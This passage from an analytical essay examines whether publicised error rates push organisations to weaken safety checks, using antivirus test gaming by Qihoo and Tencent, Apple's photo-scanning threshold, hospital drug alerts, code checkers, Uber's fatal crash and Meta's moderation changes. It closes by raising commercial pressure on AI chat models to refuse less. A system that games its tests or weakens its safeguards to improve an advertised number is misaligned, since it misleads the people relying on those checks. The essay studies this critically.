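Qihoo told the laboratories that it had adjusted some settings for the tests, such as turning on detection of cracked software and licence-key generators and sending online lookups to servers closer to the laboratories. It admitted the difference in engines only after several requests. It publicly accused its rivals Baidu and Tencent of submitting special versions too. The laboratories found differences in those products but accepted the companies' reasons and concluded that neither had gained an advantage.

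Qihoo's case fails the first test of cause, at least as an example of a company weakening a check to improve its score. Qihoo sent the laboratories a stronger version than its users got, and the good results hid how weak the ordinary version was. The laboratories did not accuse it of reducing its users' protection to do well in tests. It is unclear why users got the weaker engine. A commenter on Cluley's article suspected that Qihoo wanted to avoid paying Bitdefender, but gave no evidence.

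Qihoo may have chosen its engine for the tests partly to avoid false positives. A forum user, coolcfan, wrote in *AV-Comparatives* that Baidu and Tencent had accused Qihoo of leaving out the QVM engine for this reason. This is a second-hand report of an accusation by competitors, so it deserves little weight.

Within days the laboratories also caught Tencent, this time over its speed scores. AV-Test measures how much antivirus software slows a computer down. It found a product that recognised certain files and programs by name and skipped them, and Softpedia's *Security Vendor Tencent Optimizes Antivirus for Better Independent Test Results* identified the company as Tencent. iTnews' *Security vendor Tencent found cheating in tests* reported that the product did much worse when testers renamed their tools. These exceptions were in all recent public versions. Virus Bulletin told The Register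 (2015) that they did very little for normal users and could even reduce their protection.

This is the best evidence among these cases that a published score weakened a check. A list of the names of a laboratory's tools has hardly any use outside the laboratory, so Tencent would have had almost no reason to write one without the speed test. But the score had nothing to do with false positives, and although AV-Test called the exceptions a security risk, it gave no example of malware they had let through.

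### Apple's one in a trillion

In August 2021, Apple announced that iPhones would compare photos being uploaded to iCloud, its online storage service, with digital fingerprints of known child sexual abuse images. Before the filter was in use, Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging any given account would be less than one in a trillion per year.

A single false match was much more likely than that. Apple had found 3 in a test on 100 million ordinary photos. To be safe, it assumed a rate of one in a million, about 33 times higher, and a photo library bigger than any customer's. From these assumptions, it calculated that an account should need 30 matches before an Apple employee looked at them.

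The calculation is easy to reconstruct if false matches happen independently of each other. At one false match per million photos, a library of N photos produces λ = N ÷ 1,000,000 false matches on average. The chance of at least t of them is then

P = 1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(t−1)/(t−1)!)

With a threshold of 30 matches, the chance of wrongly flagging an account stays below one in a trillion for libraries of up to about 5.7 million photos, far more than most people have. A threshold of 15 would be enough for 1 million photos, and 8 would be enough for 100,000. Someone with 100,000 photos could have stored 29 known abuse images without setting off the filter, although Apple could have kept its promise to that person with the lower threshold. New abuse images would not have counted because they were not in the database.

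The formula also assumes that false matches happen by chance. Within two weeks of the announcement, programmers had extracted a version of the matching software from Apple's operating system and made pairs of different images that it treated as identical. Apple replied that a second check on its servers would catch such images. Still, a rate measured on ordinary photos doesn't show how often false matches would occur if people made them on purpose.

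Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and dropped it in December 2022, for reasons that had little to do with the error rate. Privacy groups and security researchers feared that governments would force Apple to search for other kinds of material. Apple made much the same argument in a 2023 letter to the Heat Initiative, a child-safety group, writing that scanning for one type of content could lead to mass surveillance. It added that the system would give data thieves new weaknesses to exploit.

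The link between the advertised figure and the threshold is unusually clear, because Apple said it chose 30 images to keep its promise. It might have chosen the same number without advertising anything, since a false accusation of this crime can ruin a life. There was also no older check on iCloud photos to weaken. The promise made a planned filter less sensitive, so that accounts with up to 29 known images would not have been flagged. Apple then cancelled the filter for other reasons, so accounts with thousands of known images also go unflagged.

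### Turnitin's missing 15%

In 2023 Turnitin's chief product officer, Annie Chechitelli, estimated that the company's detector found about 85% of AI writing. She said it let roughly 15% go by to keep false positives below 1%. On the second test of cause, her statement supports the reason given in Turnitin's guide.

Turnitin had therefore disclosed both rates, at least roughly, by the time Vanderbilt switched the detector off that August. But Vanderbilt's calculation used only the 1% false positive rate. Suppose that students write a tenth of its 75,000 papers with AI, and that the 15% miss rate applies to whole papers. The detector would then wrongly flag up to 675 honest papers, catch 6,375 AI-written ones and miss 1,125. Switching it off would prevent those false flags but raise the misses to 7,500.

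With these invented proportions, Vanderbilt's decision makes sense if one false flag does more harm than nine or ten missed papers. Many teachers would probably agree that it does, especially since students can't easily prove they wrote something themselves. The less AI writing there is, the stronger the case for switching off the detector.

The 15% estimate is probably too low now, because Chechitelli gave it more than a year before Turnitin began hiding scores below 20%.

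## Do warnings get switched off even when no figure is advertised?

Vanderbilt had an advertised error rate to cite when it switched off Turnitin's detector. Doctors and programmers often ignore or switch off warnings even when no error rate is advertised, because the warnings interrupt them and usually turn out not to matter, a pattern researchers call alert fatigue. Alert fatigue would weaken some safety checks even if no figures were published, so publicity can explain only the weakening beyond that.

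### Drug alerts in hospitals

When a doctor enters a prescription, hospital software can warn of an allergy, a dangerous dose or a clash with another drug. The doctor can usually override the warning. Hospitals have little reason to advertise how few needless warnings their doctors see, because patients don't choose a hospital on that basis.

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies, in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of alerts on average. For dose warnings, the range was 82% to 97%. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, Alalawi and Aldosari, 2023) found that doctors at a hospital in Medina overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug interaction warnings (92%). Some narrower alerts are overridden less often. *User Actions within a Clinical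 Decision Support Alert* reports a 60% override rate for a warning about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease.

An override can be the right decision. In most of the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists or doctors checked records to judge whether the overrides were justified. Two of these studies looked at dose warnings in intensive care at about the same time. Doctors overrode 93% of the warnings in the first study and 97% in the second, but the reviewers approved of 89% of the overrides in the first and only 44% in the second. That is about 10 unjustified overrides per 100 warnings in the first study and 54 in the second, so an override rate is a poor measure of the danger to patients. Only five of the 23 studies examined harm, and all five linked unjustified overrides to more adverse drug effects.

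Doctors can also be more selective than they appear from overall override rates. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers a warning for patients whose genes make them slow to break down common painkillers such as ibuprofen. Doctors overrode 882 of 2,361 warnings, or 37%. They overrode 60% of the warnings for patients who had taken a painkiller of this kind before and 4% of those for everyone else. Many of the doctors probably reasoned that the patient had already tolerated the drug, which Poly and colleagues found to be one of the most common reasons for overriding. Repeated false alarms can still turn overriding into a habit, as *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns, and doctors may then overlook an important alert.

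*Towards The Automated, Empirical Filtering of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* examined drugs that interact with vitamin K antagonists, a group of blood thinners that includes warfarin. All the hospitals in the study had used alert software before, and doctors at each one had gone beyond overriding alerts and asked for all of them to be switched off. The study attributes this to alert fatigue and does not mention any published error rate.

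The doctors may have been right. None of the drugs that supposedly interact with these blood thinners raised the risk of bleeding or clots significantly above the usual level for patients in the same hospital. But that level was already high, so the result doesn't show that the interactions are harmless.

A hospital can also weaken a warning without removing it. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions* gives figures for a hospital whose software has three alert levels.

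| Level of alert | Prescriptions flagged | Prescriptions stopped | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 3,321 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 37,039 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 517 | 1.0% |

The hospital had moved some kinds of problem, such as drugs prescribed for the wrong condition, down to the reminder level, where doctors ignored almost everything. Across all three levels, the alerts stopped 33% of the prescriptions they flagged. Deleting the reminders would raise that figure to 56% and lose only 517 of the 40,877 prescriptions the alerts stopped. The hospital would have a good reason to delete the reminders, or to make them harder to ignore, even if nobody saw the figure.

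### When fewer alerts are safer

Removing alerts wholesale would probably harm patients. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (Bell, Khimji and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 69 studies, and alerts improved prescribing in 58 of them. Only 11 studies measured patient outcomes, and seven of those found a benefit, such as fewer falls or less kidney damage. Most of the 69 studies fell short on quality, and only 8 of the 13 randomised trials found better prescribing, compared with 50 of the 56 other studies.

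One of those trials shows that an alert can endanger patients. It tested an alert that made it very hard for doctors to prescribe warfarin together with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole. Doctors prescribed the combination less often, but some patients who needed the antibiotic got it late, and others came off warfarin by accident. The researchers ended the trial early. Bell and colleagues record no lasting harm from either problem, so stopping the alert removed a risk to patients but did not measurably improve their health.

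Other hospitals have cut alerts on purpose. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* describes a large academic medical centre where doctors received an average of 48 alerts per admission. A later review classed 92% of these as clinically insignificant. The centre withdrew the system and redesigned it with narrower criteria. This cut alerts by 75%, and doctors were more accepting of the new version.

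By these numbers, about 4 of the original 48 alerts mattered, and the redesign left 12. Those 12 could easily include all 4, but the doctors' approval doesn't establish whether they do. Checking would require counts of the dangerous prescriptions that got through before and after the change, which the account doesn't include.

The safest alerts to cut are those that fire by mistake. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that tells doctors to verify a new patient's medicines. It fires if a doctor opens the list before the pharmacists have finished their part. Correcting the timing would spare doctors these interruptions without letting through additional dangerous prescriptions.

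### Code checkers

Programmers use static analysis tools, which search source code for mistakes without running it. In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), the makers of one such tool, Coverity, wrote that people started to ignore it once more than about 30% of its reports were false. When programmers didn't understand a real bug, they dismissed it as false, which lowered their trust in the tool and led them to dismiss more reports. Coverity aimed for less than 20% false positives in its established checks.

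These percentages are shares of the tool's reports, so 30% false positives means a precision of 70%. The first few reports matter most. Coverity's makers guessed that three false reports at the start might be enough to turn people against the tool. If each report has a 20% chance of being false, the chance that a customer's first three are all false is 0.8%. If each has a 50% chance, it is 12.5%.

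Coverity gave up finding some real bugs to keep programmers' trust. For many years it left out checks for concurrency errors, which happen when parts of a program running at the same time interfere with each other. The tool could find these errors without much difficulty, but many users could not understand the explanation. Coverity dropped other complicated checks for the same reason, and its commercial product fell behind the research version in some ways. When finding more bugs would have meant raising more false alarms, the developers typically chose fewer false alarms.

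Coverity's sales process added to the pressure. An engineer would run the tool on millions of lines of a potential customer's code and present the results a few hours later, with no time to remove the false positives first. The buyer therefore saw the false positives and could ask about any of them on the spot. Bugs the tool missed were normally invisible, unless the customer had planted bugs on purpose or checked whether the tool found one that had hurt them before.

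Such a trial has much the same effect as an advertised false positive rate, even though only one company sees the result. The bugs a tool misses can be hard to notice, even for the people who build it. For example, a fault in Coverity's early research version made it skip most uses of arrays, a basic way of storing data, for more than nine months.

Some Coverity customers avoided upgrading to a stronger version of the tool because of bug counts that nobody advertised. Managers wanted to show their bosses a falling number of bugs, and a better checker reported more. At one company, programmers had fixed about 1,200 of the 2,400 errors that Coverity had reported when an upgrade raised the total to 3,600. The manager was furious, because the new total seemed to undo all that work. Some companies never upgraded, and others avoided doing it before a meeting or a release.

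SonarSource, which also makes code checkers, openly defends missing some real vulnerabilities to avoid false alarms. Its *Why we Prefer "Reasonable" False Negatives to Raising False Positives* (2021) describes a hypothetical program with 12 real vulnerabilities. A typical tool might raise 500 issues, and programmers would give up before they found the 12. SonarSource would rather report 10 of the vulnerabilities, have programmers fix them, and miss the other two.

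Whether this is a good trade depends on how people respond to warnings:

share of harm stopped = (1 − miss rate) × share of true warnings that people act on

Reporting 10 vulnerabilities instead of 12 raises the miss rate from zero to 17%. To make up for that, the share of true warnings that programmers act on has to rise by a fifth, for example from 50% to 60%. That seems easy for a tool that starts with 500 reports, most of them false. It is much harder for a tool that programmers trust, because they already act on most of its warnings. If they act on more than 83% of them, even acting on every remaining warning would not make up for the two extra misses.

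SonarSource used invented numbers and gave no measured miss rate. It was also promoting its products, and programmers' dislike of false alarms is both a good reason to loosen a checker and a good selling point, so it is hard to tell which mattered more to the company.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had restricted the car's emergency braking, partly to avoid false alarms. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates such crashes but does not assign blame. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds from the car's data:

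- **5.6 seconds before impact:** The car's radar detected Herzberg. Over the next four seconds the software classified her as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, and it discarded her earlier positions each time the classification changed. It therefore failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.
- **1.2 seconds:** The software recognised that a collision was imminent. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed, and a one-second pause began. The car gave the human operator no warning.
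- **0.2 seconds:** The pause ended. The car sounded an alarm and started a plan to slow down gradually.
- **Impact:** The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph. The operator, who had been looking down at a phone, had grabbed the steering wheel 0.02 seconds earlier.

Uber called the pause "action suppression". It gave the software time to check that the danger was real and the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that it had added the pause because a false alarm could make the car brake or swerve violently. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision. If hard braking could only soften the impact, the car slowed gently and left any further action to the operator.

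The pause may have mattered less than a separate limit on how quickly the car's braking could increase. Its deceleration could grow by only 5 m/s² each second, so it needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum of 7 m/s². A rough calculation from the recorded speeds suggests that if the car had braked without the pause but under this limit, it would still have hit Herzberg at 30 to 35 mph. After the crash, Uber raised the limit to 20 m/s² each second. With that setting and no pause, the impact speed would have been a little over 20 mph.

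The car also had Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking system, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The Los Angeles Times (2018) quoted the NTSB's preliminary explanation that emergency braking was off under computer control "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior". The final report gives a different reason for disabling Volvo's system. Uber and Volvo both told investigators that their radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and that the brakes had no way of prioritizing conflicting commands. On this account, Uber switched off Volvo's system because of a technical conflict, not false alarms.

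Volvo simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly. By December 2018, Uber and Volvo had solved both technical problems, and Volvo's system stayed on during tests.

Press reports suggest another motive for restricting the car's braking. Business Insider, which spoke to seven current and former employees and saw internal documents, reported that in November 2017 the product team asked engineers to consider "rider-experience metrics" and to allow only one "bad experience" per ride at a big year-end demonstration. Two days later, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency.

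Matousek and Bort reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* that the decision was partly an attempt to impress Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a ride planned for about April 2018. Fortune (2018) reported that Khosrowshahi had cancelled a visit planned for that month, and that Uber had intended to launch a self-driving car service in Arizona by December.

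In their email, the engineers gave safety as the reason, arguing that sudden manoeuvres could be dangerous if other drivers were not paying attention and that the operator should handle real emergencies. Uber's leaders later played down the reporting and implied that it wasn't factual, according to Business Insider.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It also found that Uber had made testing riskier by disabling Volvo's system without fully replacing it, and by not letting the car brake hard to lessen the impact of an unavoidable crash. But it accepted that a brief pause may be technically reasonable in an unfinished system that is prone to false alarms. It did not mention demonstration rides or passengers' comfort in its findings.

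The evidence that the ride metrics caused the change is weak. The metrics came only two days before it, and the engineers did not cite them. Fear of false alarms could have led to the same decision. Uber later removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. This may not mean that the car had never needed the pause, because by then Uber was testing at no more than 25 mph, compared with 45 mph before the crash.

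Uber may have removed a human check partly to raise another number, the miles its cars drove. In autumn 2017 it went from two operators per car to one, and it told the NTSB that this let it run more test cars. It could also log more miles with the same staff. Business Insider reported that the head of the self-driving unit wanted to show Khosrowshahi impressive figures such as miles driven. Uber later acknowledged that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives". Counting miles without human help, which is close to what California makes companies report, could discourage operators from taking control when they should.

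Reducing false alarms also did nothing to keep the remaining operator alert. The NTSB cites research showing that the less often an automatic system fails, the worse people are at noticing when it does. During the trip, the operator looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving.

### How far annoyance goes

Annoyance explains the weakening of safety checks best when false positives are common and the people they interrupt can do something about them. Doctors who receive 48 alerts per admission would want fewer even if no figure were advertised. Users of coding agents who approve nearly every request are probably reacting to frequent interruptions too.

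Annoyance should fade as false positives become rare. Setting B in the earlier example wrongly blocks one harmless request in 1,000. Someone who makes 10 harmless requests a day would be wrongly blocked about once every 100 days, and few people would give up a chatbot over that. If the developer raises the threshold again to get the rate down to one in 10,000, it becomes more likely that they want to advertise the lower figure. They may also be trying to prevent rare but serious harm, since a single false positive can be disastrous if it accuses someone of a crime or blocks an urgent request.

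Annoyance also can't explain changes that spare ordinary users no interruptions, such as Tencent's special treatment of a laboratory's test programs.

Bug counts and mileage targets show that a number can influence a check even if only a manager sees it. Comparing companies that advertise a figure with companies that don't could therefore understate the influence of numbers, since both groups may have internal targets. A more informative study would follow one check before and after its figure became public and count users' complaints throughout. If complaints stayed level while the developer kept loosening the check, users' annoyance would be a poor explanation for the loosening.

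## What changed at Meta when it set out to report fewer moderation mistakes?

Meta loosened its moderation of Facebook and Instagram in January 2025 and then began to report how far its mistakes had fallen. It had already been publishing other figures for years, so outsiders can compare the reported drop in mistakes with some of the harm.

### The share found before anyone complained

Meta still uses its older headline figure, the proactive rate, which is the share of removed content that the company found before any user reported it. In the first half of 2026, Meta acted on 33.2 million pieces of child abuse content worldwide and found over 97% of them itself, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta acted on 5.3 mn pieces of child abuse content in H1'26* (2026). It also removed 159 million scam ads in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026*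 (2026).

Users had reported the other 8% of those ads, about 13 million, and the figure leaves out any that went unnoticed. Facebook (2019) listed four reasons why people see harmful content: the company finds it too late, takes too long to review it, wrongly leaves it up after review, or never learns of it. It added that in some cases the last reason matters more than slow removal.

Careless filtering can also raise the proactive rate. If Meta's filters remove 90 posts and users report another 10, the rate is 90%. If the filters also remove 100 harmless posts and Meta doesn't notice the mistake, the rate rises to 95%. Critics now accuse Meta of filtering too little, which is the opposite of what a company would do if it cared only about this rate.

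### The changes of January 2025

On 7 January 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained of "too many mistakes and too much censorship" and announced a new approach. Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations* and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) give the main changes:

- Automatic filters would look only for illegal content and severe violations, such as terrorism, child sexual exploitation and drugs. For anything less severe, Meta would generally wait until a user reported it.
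- Meta audited its automatic systems and turned off those that made too many mistakes while it worked on improving them.
- It raised the thresholds of other systems, and in some cases required several layers of review before removing a post.
- It dropped some of its rules on topics such as immigration and gender. According to Platformer's *Meta surrenders to the right on speech*, the new rules allowed some criticisms of immigrants, women and transgender people that Meta had previously treated as harmful.
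- In the US, it replaced professional fact-checkers with Community Notes, which users write and rate themselves.

The looser hate speech rules applied worldwide immediately, while other major changes started in the US, according to the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025). As an exception, Meta continued to hide bullying from teenagers without waiting for someone to report it.

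Meta also gave some of its classifiers extra information to make them more accurate, which can reduce misses as well as false positives. Dropping a rule, by contrast, changes which posts count as harmful. If the new rules allow a post that the December 2024 rules prohibited, leaving it up no longer counts as a miss, and removing it now counts as a false positive.

### The figures since then

Meta estimated that in December 2024 it was removing millions of posts a day, and that one or two in every ten removals may have been mistakes. The table shows Meta's later figures on mistakes alongside the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook, which is the estimated share of views that go to such content.

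| Period | Mistakes | Violent content on Facebook | Meta's explanation for the change in violent content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | 10–20% of removals | 0.06–0.07% | |
| First quarter of 2025 | Down about 50% in the US | About 0.09% | More people shared it, and Meta was reducing mistakes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | Down over 75% in the US | Up | Changes to reduce mistakes |
| Third quarter of 2025 | Under 10% of removals on Facebook and under 13% on Instagram | Up | Largely new training for the reviewers who label samples |
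| Fourth quarter of 2025 | Rate steady, apart from a bug | 0.15–0.16%, down from 0.19–0.20% | Adjustments to automatic detection |
| Second quarter of 2026 | About 9% of removals on Facebook and 8% on Instagram | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

The first two falls in mistakes are hard to check. Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* (2025) pointed out that Meta did not explain how it calculated the 50% figure. The 75% figure was "on a weekly basis", according to Meta, and covered only the US.

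Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), published in December, gave the first worldwide figures. It put precision, the share of removals that were correct, at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram. It also reported that Meta had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gave the totals behind these rates, which were more than 36.5 million wrongly removed items on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or more than 570,000 a day across the two. The 0.1% figure sounds far better than the precision figures because it divides the same mistakes by hundreds of billions of posts, most of which no filter would ever have blocked.

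These totals leave out mistakenly deleted accounts because Meta defines its count of false positives as a number of content items. Losing an account is usually worse than losing a post, and *Meta’s AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Meta's AI was deleting whole Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that users often had to appeal to another AI.

### Halving the mistakes by halving the removals

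A platform can halve its mistakes by halving its removals, as the earlier example with 91% precision showed, or by removing posts more accurately. Suppose it starts with 100 million removals and a precision of 85%.

| | Removals | Precision | Wrongly removed | Correctly removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 million | 85% | 15 million | 85 million |
| Half as many removals | 50 million | 85% | 7.5 million | 42.5 million |
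| More accurate removals | 100 million | 92.5% | 7.5 million | 92.5 million |

In both cases the platform could announce that it had cut mistakes by 50%, but in the first it would remove 42.5 million fewer rule-breaking posts than before, and in the second 7.5 million more.

Meta did remove much less content. Engadget reported that Facebook's spam removals fell from 730 million in the last quarter of 2024 to 366 million in the next. If the share of removals made in error stayed the same, that drop alone would halve the number of mistaken spam removals. The similarity to the 50% drop in mistakes that Meta reported may be a coincidence, since the spam figures are worldwide and Meta's figure covers only the United States. Engadget also reported that Facebook removed 1 billion fake accounts, down from 1.4 billion, and 3.4 million pieces of hateful content, the fewest since 2018. However, Meta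 blamed a bug for a drop in removals under its organised hate policy, and spam removals on Instagram rose.

Meta's own precision figures also suggest that better accuracy explains only part of the 75% fall in mistakes. Its estimate for December 2024 implies a precision of 80–90%, meaning that 80–90% of removals were correct. If precision then rose from 80% to 90%, the error rate halved, and removals would also have to halve for mistakes to fall by 75%. If precision rose from 85% to 90%, removals would have to fall by 62.5%. Without fewer removals, precision would have to rise from 80% to 95%, or from 85% to about 96%.

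This comparison is rough because precision in the US may have improved more than precision worldwide, and because the estimate for December 2024 left out large spam attacks, which the later figures may include.

The volume of spam can also hide mistakes in other categories. Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam each quarter but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement, and Meta acknowledges that overall precision mostly reflects the largest categories. If Facebook removed 350 million pieces of content as spam with 92% precision and 5 million as violent threats with 50% precision, overall precision would still be 91%.

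### How much harm people saw

Meta's *Cross-Policy Data* gives the number of removals, their precision, and the number of false positives across all of Meta's rules. It has no total for harmful posts that Meta missed, so the closest measure is the prevalence estimate for each policy area. Reviewers label a sample of what people view, so the estimate includes harmful posts that no filter or user flagged.

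Bullying and harassment on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter of 2025, which Meta attributed to a spike in March. The rise is small, but Meta's *Bullying and Harassment* explains that the estimate counts only cases a reviewer can recognise without deeper context. It would exclude, for example, a cruel joke that only the victim's classmates understand.

Violent content rose more, by somewhere between 29% and 50% in the same quarter, and by mid-2026 its measured prevalence was about three times as high as in late 2024. Much of that increase may come from changes in measurement, which Meta has made repeatedly:

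- In the second quarter of 2024, new training for the people who label samples raised the figure for violent content on Facebook, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024).
- In the second quarter of 2025, better measurement raised the figure for nudity and sexual activity on Instagram. Meta said that actual views had not increased.
- In the third quarter of 2025, more training and new review procedures raised the figures for violent content and nudity on both platforms, and for bullying on Facebook.
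- Meta gave the same explanation in March 2026 for a rise in nudity on Instagram from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%.
- It also announced in March 2026 that it would use AI to help measure prevalence from its next reports onward.

Meta said that the labelling changes "largely" explained the third-quarter rises, so other factors may have contributed. Meta could settle whether they did by having its newly trained reviewers relabel a sample from 2024.

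Meta is also giving AI models a larger role in removing content. If similar models both remove posts and help estimate prevalence, a kind of post that they fail to recognise will stay up and be missing from the estimate. Meta has not said how similar the models are.

The digital rights group SMEX (2025) objected that Meta's prevalence figures from before and after January 2025 are not comparable, because Meta now measures prevalence under looser rules. This is a good objection to any figure for hateful content. SMEX also argued that prevalence looks lower because Meta's filters now detect less. That argument is less convincing, because reviewers label a sample of views whether or not a filter has flagged anything.

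The most informative change came in late 2025, when Meta adjusted its automatic detection. Violent content on Facebook then fell by about a fifth, from 0.19–0.20% to 0.15–0.16%. Meta reported that its rate of mistakes stayed the same that quarter, apart from a bug that very briefly more than doubled false positives. So its filter settings seem to affect how much violence people see, and Meta could reduce that amount without making more mistakes.

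In its latest report, Meta said violent content on Facebook had risen back to 0.20–0.21% and blamed real-world events. Instagram's figure rose by the same amount, from 0.09–0.10% to 0.14–0.15%. One would expect more violence in the news to raise both figures together, but the new way of measuring could also have done so. Over the same period, nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta credits to AI models that closed gaps in its enforcement.

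Outside groups have found larger increases in harm. The Center for Countering Digital Hate examined almost 8 million Facebook comments addressed to members of the US Congress and found that abuse tripled after Meta's changes (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). The abuse included explicit calls for murder (eNCA, 2026, *Threats to US lawmakers spiked after Meta eased moderation*). The centre campaigns for stricter moderation, and American politics could have become angrier over the same period whatever Meta did. Counting abusive comments to the same politicians on a platform that had kept its rules would help to separate the effect of Meta's changes from that of angrier politics.

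### Mistakes, less searching or politics

Meta has a good case that its old filters did damage. It estimated that 10 to 20 percent of its removals in December 2024 were mistakes. In July 2026, Benjamin Good, a Meta policy director, told an Australian royal commission on antisemitism that after the attacks of 7 October 2023, Meta had removed posts in which Jewish users spoke out against antisemitism.

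Groups with no stake in Meta's figures agreed with the company about its filters. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, welcomed Meta's admission that automatic flagging caused many mistakes, and EFF (2025) mentioned reports that some of these mistakes had heavily censored LGBTQ+ content. FIRE, an American free speech organisation, supported limiting automatic flagging to the most severe violations. *Meta's bet on decentralized moderation could be working*, from the think tank R Street Institute, called the 50% fall in mistakes "startling" and treated it as a promising sign.

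Critics reply that Meta made fewer mistakes because it was looking for less violating content. Social Media Today made this point about the precision figures, and noted that proactive detection of bullying had dropped by 20% over three quarters. The critics' best evidence is the drop in removals of hateful content. Facebook removed 5.8 million pieces in the last quarter of 2024 and 1.2 million in the third quarter of 2025, a fall of 79%, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*. When the commission asked Good for a plausible explanation, Good answered, "I truly don't know, and I don't want to speculate."

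Avoided mistakes could explain the whole of that fall only if at least 79% of the earlier removals had been wrong. Meta estimated that 10–20% of removals across all its rules were mistakes. Hateful content is probably harder to judge than most, but that is unlikely to account for such a large difference. Most of the fall must therefore come from rules that now allow more, filters that search for less, or users who post less hate. How much each contributed cannot be determined from the available figures.

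Waiting for reports works only if users make them and Meta acts on them. Good agreed that some content may stay up because nobody reports it, and said Meta was monitoring this carefully. In April 2026 the Anti-Defamation League, an American group that fights antisemitism, said Instagram had failed to remove 93% of the hateful and extremist content that the league's researchers had reported. The league chose the posts, and some of them may be allowed under Meta's looser rules. But all of them had been reported, so a lack of reports can't be the reason they stayed up.

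The number of reports is also hard to interpret. In the EU, reports of bullying on Facebook fell by about 30% between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to Social Media Today. There may have been less bullying, or users may have stopped bothering to report it.

Many observers thought the real reason was political. Zuckerberg made the announcement 13 days before Donald Trump became president again, and Platformer described the changes as a surrender to the right. EFF found it striking how selectively Meta had loosened its rules, particularly in allowing more anti-LGBTQ+ speech. Good described the aim as letting people say on Meta's platforms what they were saying in Congress and on the news.

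Politics and concern about mistakes probably both motivated Meta, but in different parts of its moderation system. Politics explains the new rules on immigration and gender much better, because removing a post that breaks a rule is not a mistake, even if a new government dislikes the rule. It doesn't explain the changes to spam filters well, since they have no obvious partisan side.

Saving money is a weaker explanation for Meta's January 2025 decision. Meta cut its moderation staff in the EU from about 7,700 to 5,900 and plans to replace more people with AI, but it made that cut in 2026, too late to be evidence of its motives a year earlier.

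### Did the published figure cause the changes?

Timing, the first test of cause, gives little support to the idea that the mistake figures led to the changes. Meta's announcement in January 2025 already included its estimate that one or two in ten removals may have been mistakes, but the company did not report a reduction in mistakes until May or its precision until December. It may have planned these later figures from the start, but there is no evidence of that. The proactive rate, which Meta had advertised for years, should have discouraged the changes, because it falls when the company waits for users to report posts. Meta made them anyway, and the rate fell across a range of policy areas in the first quarter of 2025.

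On the second test, Zuckerberg and Good both cited mistakes as a reason for the changes. Good told the commission that over-enforcement "was the problem motivating the changes". These statements suggest that Meta wanted to make fewer mistakes, but not that it wanted to advertise fewer, and both people were speaking in public. An internal document about the planned figures would be better evidence.

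The third test is whether Meta would have made the changes without publicity for its mistake figures. It probably would have, since it had to consider users' complaints and a new government.

The figures could have influenced later changes, because once Meta had announced that mistakes were down by half, its staff knew the next report would have to show further progress. The following quarter, Meta reported a fall of over 75%. But it also acted against the rise in violent content, and the best-documented changes since then have strengthened detection. When Meta first published its precision, it said it would use the figure to hold itself accountable for further improvement, so precision is now a public target. So far it has stayed at about 91% on Facebook and risen from over 87% to about 92% on Instagram, but Meta has not published a miss rate alongside it.

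## Does pressure to refuse less loosen the safeguards on AI chat models?

Meta advertises how rarely it removes harmless posts, and companies that sell AI chat models advertise how rarely their models refuse harmless requests. Over-refusal annoys customers, while answering a harmful request usually pleases the person who made it. Developers therefore have good commercial reasons to make their models refuse less, whether or not they publish a refusal rate.

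### How over-refusal became a selling point

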